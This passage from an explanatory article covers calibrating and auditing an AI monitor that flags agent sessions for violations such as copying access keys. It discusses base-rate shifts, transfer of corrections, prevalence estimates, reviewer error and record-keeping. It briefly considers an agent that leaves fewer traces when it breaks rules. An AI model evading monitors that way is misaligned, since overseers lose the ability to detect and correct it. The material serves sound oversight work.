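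The weighting is essential because Mohl and colleagues deliberately had people check a larger share of flagged records than of unflagged ones. One scanner, which used GPT-5.4 to look for ambiguous answer formats, had flagged 14 of the 20 flaws people confirmed, a detection rate of 70% without weighting. Each of the six misses stood for many unflagged records that nobody had read, so weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

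A random sample describes only the sessions it came from. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems with generated test cases, notes that drawing more test cases gives a more precise rate for those tests but doesn't extend it to real users. A company also has to repeat the check. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) includes a plan for auditing a language model that labels online posts about homelessness. The plan calls for a new audit of about 200 items whenever the model, prompt or categories change, and at least every quarter if the labels feed a public dashboard.

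### When violations become rarer

Suppose a software update removes most opportunities to copy access keys, and the base rate falls from about 1% to 0.1%. The monitor works as before, but its alerts are now much less likely to be true.

If the evidence is equally diagnostic, meaning that violations and harmless sessions each look the same as they used to, the correction is simple. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this a prior probability shift, and Bayes' theorem gives

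new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. If violations become ten times rarer in odds, this becomes 1 to 10, or 9%. The change moves two of the example's three groups across a threshold:

| Monitor's probability | Corrected probability | Action on the label | Best action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | Read and pause | Read and pause |
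| 50% | 9% | Read and pause | Read |
| 10% | 1.1% | Read | Log |

This change has only a small effect on the number of alerts. If the monitor catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of harmless sessions, its alerts fall by 13%, from about 585 to 509 per 10,000 sessions. The company will notice the change only if reviewers record how many alerts were true.

A rise in the base rate is more dangerous. If the odds of a violation rise tenfold, sessions rated at 1% should be rated at about 9%, but they stay in the category that nobody reads apart from a random sample. Only that sample would reveal the problem.

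*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the formula leaves any error in the original probability unchanged on the log-odds scale. If the monitor's 50% should have been 60%, the formula gives 9% instead of 13%. The formula also fails if the evidence has changed, for instance because a new agent breaks the rules less often but leaves fewer traces when it does.

### Using a correction on a different task

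A company with many checked coding sessions may also want to use them to correct the monitor's numbers for customer-service chats. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well such corrections transfer. Thirteen AI judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains of 40 items each: school mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, dialogue summaries, programming and common misconceptions.

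The researchers fitted a correction on 24 items from one domain (the source) and tested it on 24 from another (the target). The main experiment used eight small judges and covered 448 combinations of judge, source and target. The researchers tried two standard corrections, temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a fixed number, which can pull overconfident probabilities towards 50%. Platt scaling also shifts all the probabilities up or down. For comparison, the researchers fitted both corrections on only 16 labelled items from the target domain.

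| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another domain | −0.147 | 13% of cases |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling plus an automatic base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 target items | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 target items | −0.136 | 12% |

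Sixteen labels from the right task helped more than 24 from the wrong one. The automatic base-rate correction estimated the new base rate from the judge's scores, without any labels. It helped in simulations where only the base rate had changed, but made things worse on the real transfers, where other things had changed too.

The improvements were large partly because the judges were so bad. Their average Brier score before correction was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and the best correction only brought it to about 0.24. Correction was riskier for better judges. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the score worse in 55% of cases. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 items from the target domain helped without making any case worse. Sonnet is only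 one strong model, and each result is noisy with 24 test items, but a company with a good monitor should be particularly careful about using a correction fitted on another domain.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a correction may not transfer between two domains even if the same share of answers is correct in both. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half a 75% probability. In one domain, the answers in these two groups are correct 25% and 75% of the time, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In another, the rates are reversed. Half the answers are correct in both domains and the judge gives the same mix of scores, but in the second domain every probability is wrong by 50 percentage points.

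The difference in accuracy between two domains was only weakly correlated with whether Platt scaling helped (0.25, which could be due to chance), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. The researchers also built a formal test that rejects a correction when the accuracies and average scores guarantee that it will fail. Even with 1,024 labelled items, the test caught only 13% of the bad transfers.

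Sixteen labels won't be enough for a monitor of rare violations. At a base rate of 1%, 16 random sessions have an 85% chance of containing no violations. The company would have to read many more sessions, or read mostly flagged ones and weight the results to account for that selection. It should also keep some labelled sessions aside to test the correction.

### Reporting a total

Managers often want to know how many violations there were this month, and the number of alerts is the wrong answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical screening:

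true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of harmless sessions, and it flags 700 of 10,000 sessions (7%), the estimated true violation rate is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2.4%. The report should give the manager this estimate, about 235 violations, rather than the number of flagged sessions.

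This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 1.2%, and at 7% it would be zero. If the company measured the false-alarm rate on 200 harmless sessions, the 95% interval around the estimate runs from 0 to about 6%. With 2,000 sessions, it narrows to about 1.1–3.6%.

Reading 200 random sessions from the month and counting the violations would be more precise than correcting with error rates measured on 200 harmless sessions. The standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.8. Reading 100 flagged and 100 unflagged sessions and weighting the results would reduce it to about 0.6. Choi and colleagues similarly found that, for AI judges that check exam answers, measuring a judge's error rates took fewer human labels than a direct random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions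 with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when checking GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit.

The correction is most useful when people can't read new sessions and the company must rely on an older labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike several alternatives, the correction stays unbiased when the base rate changes, as long as the monitor's two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this condition is harder to meet when comparing two agents. If the monitor flags 7% of both agents' sessions but its false-alarm rate is 5% for one and 3% for the other, the true rates are 2.4% and 4.6%.

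The same approach can correct counts for several severity levels, using a table of how often the judge confuses each level with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rated 1,000 papers on a six-level scale and overused the middle levels. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and the correction brought the count to 265. Rare levels need many labelled examples, though. Only 50 papers deserved a "strong accept", and the corrected count of 57 was no closer than the original 43.

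### When the reviewers are wrong

All these checks treat the human verdict as the truth. Reviewers also make mistakes, and in the lowest category even a few can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of violations and wrongly report a violation in 1% of harmless sessions. If the true rate is 0.035%, they will report violations in about 1% of sessions, which is about thirty times the true rate, and nearly all of those reports will be mistakes.

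Choi and colleagues point out that the formula for monitors also works for reviewers if the company knows their error rates. Otherwise, one verdict per session isn't enough to work out the true rate. A practical solution is to have a second person independently read every violation found in the lowest category and a random sample of the sessions that the first reviewer cleared. Rereading the violations catches false reports, and reading the sample gives a rough estimate of how much reviewers miss.

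Reviewers should also record a verdict before they see the monitor's. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, people could see the scanner's output while grading, which may have pulled their grades towards it. Even so, they often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgments are too biased and inconsistent to serve as a gold standard for AI judges. That is more worrying for matters of taste than for factual questions, such as whether a key left the workspace.

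### Testing the overseers

People vary so widely in how they read probability words that a company should test its own overseers instead of relying on published averages. The test can be short. Each overseer answers alone, without the definitions on screen:

- Of 100 sessions with this label, how many would you expect to contain a violation? What are the lowest and highest numbers that would not surprise you?
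- What would you do with a session that has this label, and what would you do if you had time for only half of them?
- If the violation is real, does this label tell you how serious it is?

The company then compares the answers with the scheme. An overseer who expects 50 violations in 100 "Read" sessions, when the scheme's figure is 10, may choose the right action now but stop trusting the monitor after several false alarms. Telling her the observed rate should help. Another overseer may correctly expect 10 and still say he would skip the session. He understands the label but disagrees about the action, perhaps because nobody has explained how much harm a missed violation does, or because his team faces different trade-offs and needs its own threshold.

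Mohl and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people and AI scanners using the same scale from 0 to 3, even though both groups had the same written definitions. People usually gave ambiguous cases a 1, for "potential" flaws, while the scanners often gave them higher grades.

Overseers may not do what they say they would, so the company should also check how many "Read" sessions they opened and how long they spent on them. With only ten or twenty overseers, an average will be imprecise, but the company can easily find and correct one who thinks "Log" means "no violation".

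### What to store with each report

Missing records can make these checks impossible. In the first run of Afrin and Shihab's experiment, the software gave a score of 0.5 to any answer it couldn't extract a number from, and nobody recorded which answers these were. A later run showed that this had happened with 21% of one judge's answers. In a monitoring system, a default of 50% would send every answer the software couldn't read to "Read and pause". The researchers also hadn't recorded the exact versions of the main judges. They were still able to repeat the run and got identical scores, but a company couldn't repeat it if its supplier had since replaced the model.

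| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and the monitor's unrounded probability, or a note that it gave none | Comparing probabilities with outcomes |
| The corrected probability and the version of the correction | Testing whether the correction still works |
| The label shown, and the boundaries in force that day | Auditing a category after its boundaries move |
| The versions of the monitor, its prompt and the agent | Finding what changed when the rates change |
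| The type of task and the team | Checking groups within a category |
| Which logs the monitor had, and the severity if the claim is true | Separating weak evidence from low likelihood, and adding up harm |
| Why a reviewer read the session, and its chance of selection | Weighting the sample correctly |
| Each reviewer's verdict, and whether they had seen the monitor's | Estimating reviewers' errors |
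| What the overseer saw and did, and when | Comparing actions with the scheme |

The company needs these records for unflagged sessions as well. Most entries are a few numbers and take almost no space, but the full logs that reviewers need may be too large to keep for all 99,500 sessions in the lowest category. The software can pick sessions for the random sample as they end and save their full logs before the rest are deleted.
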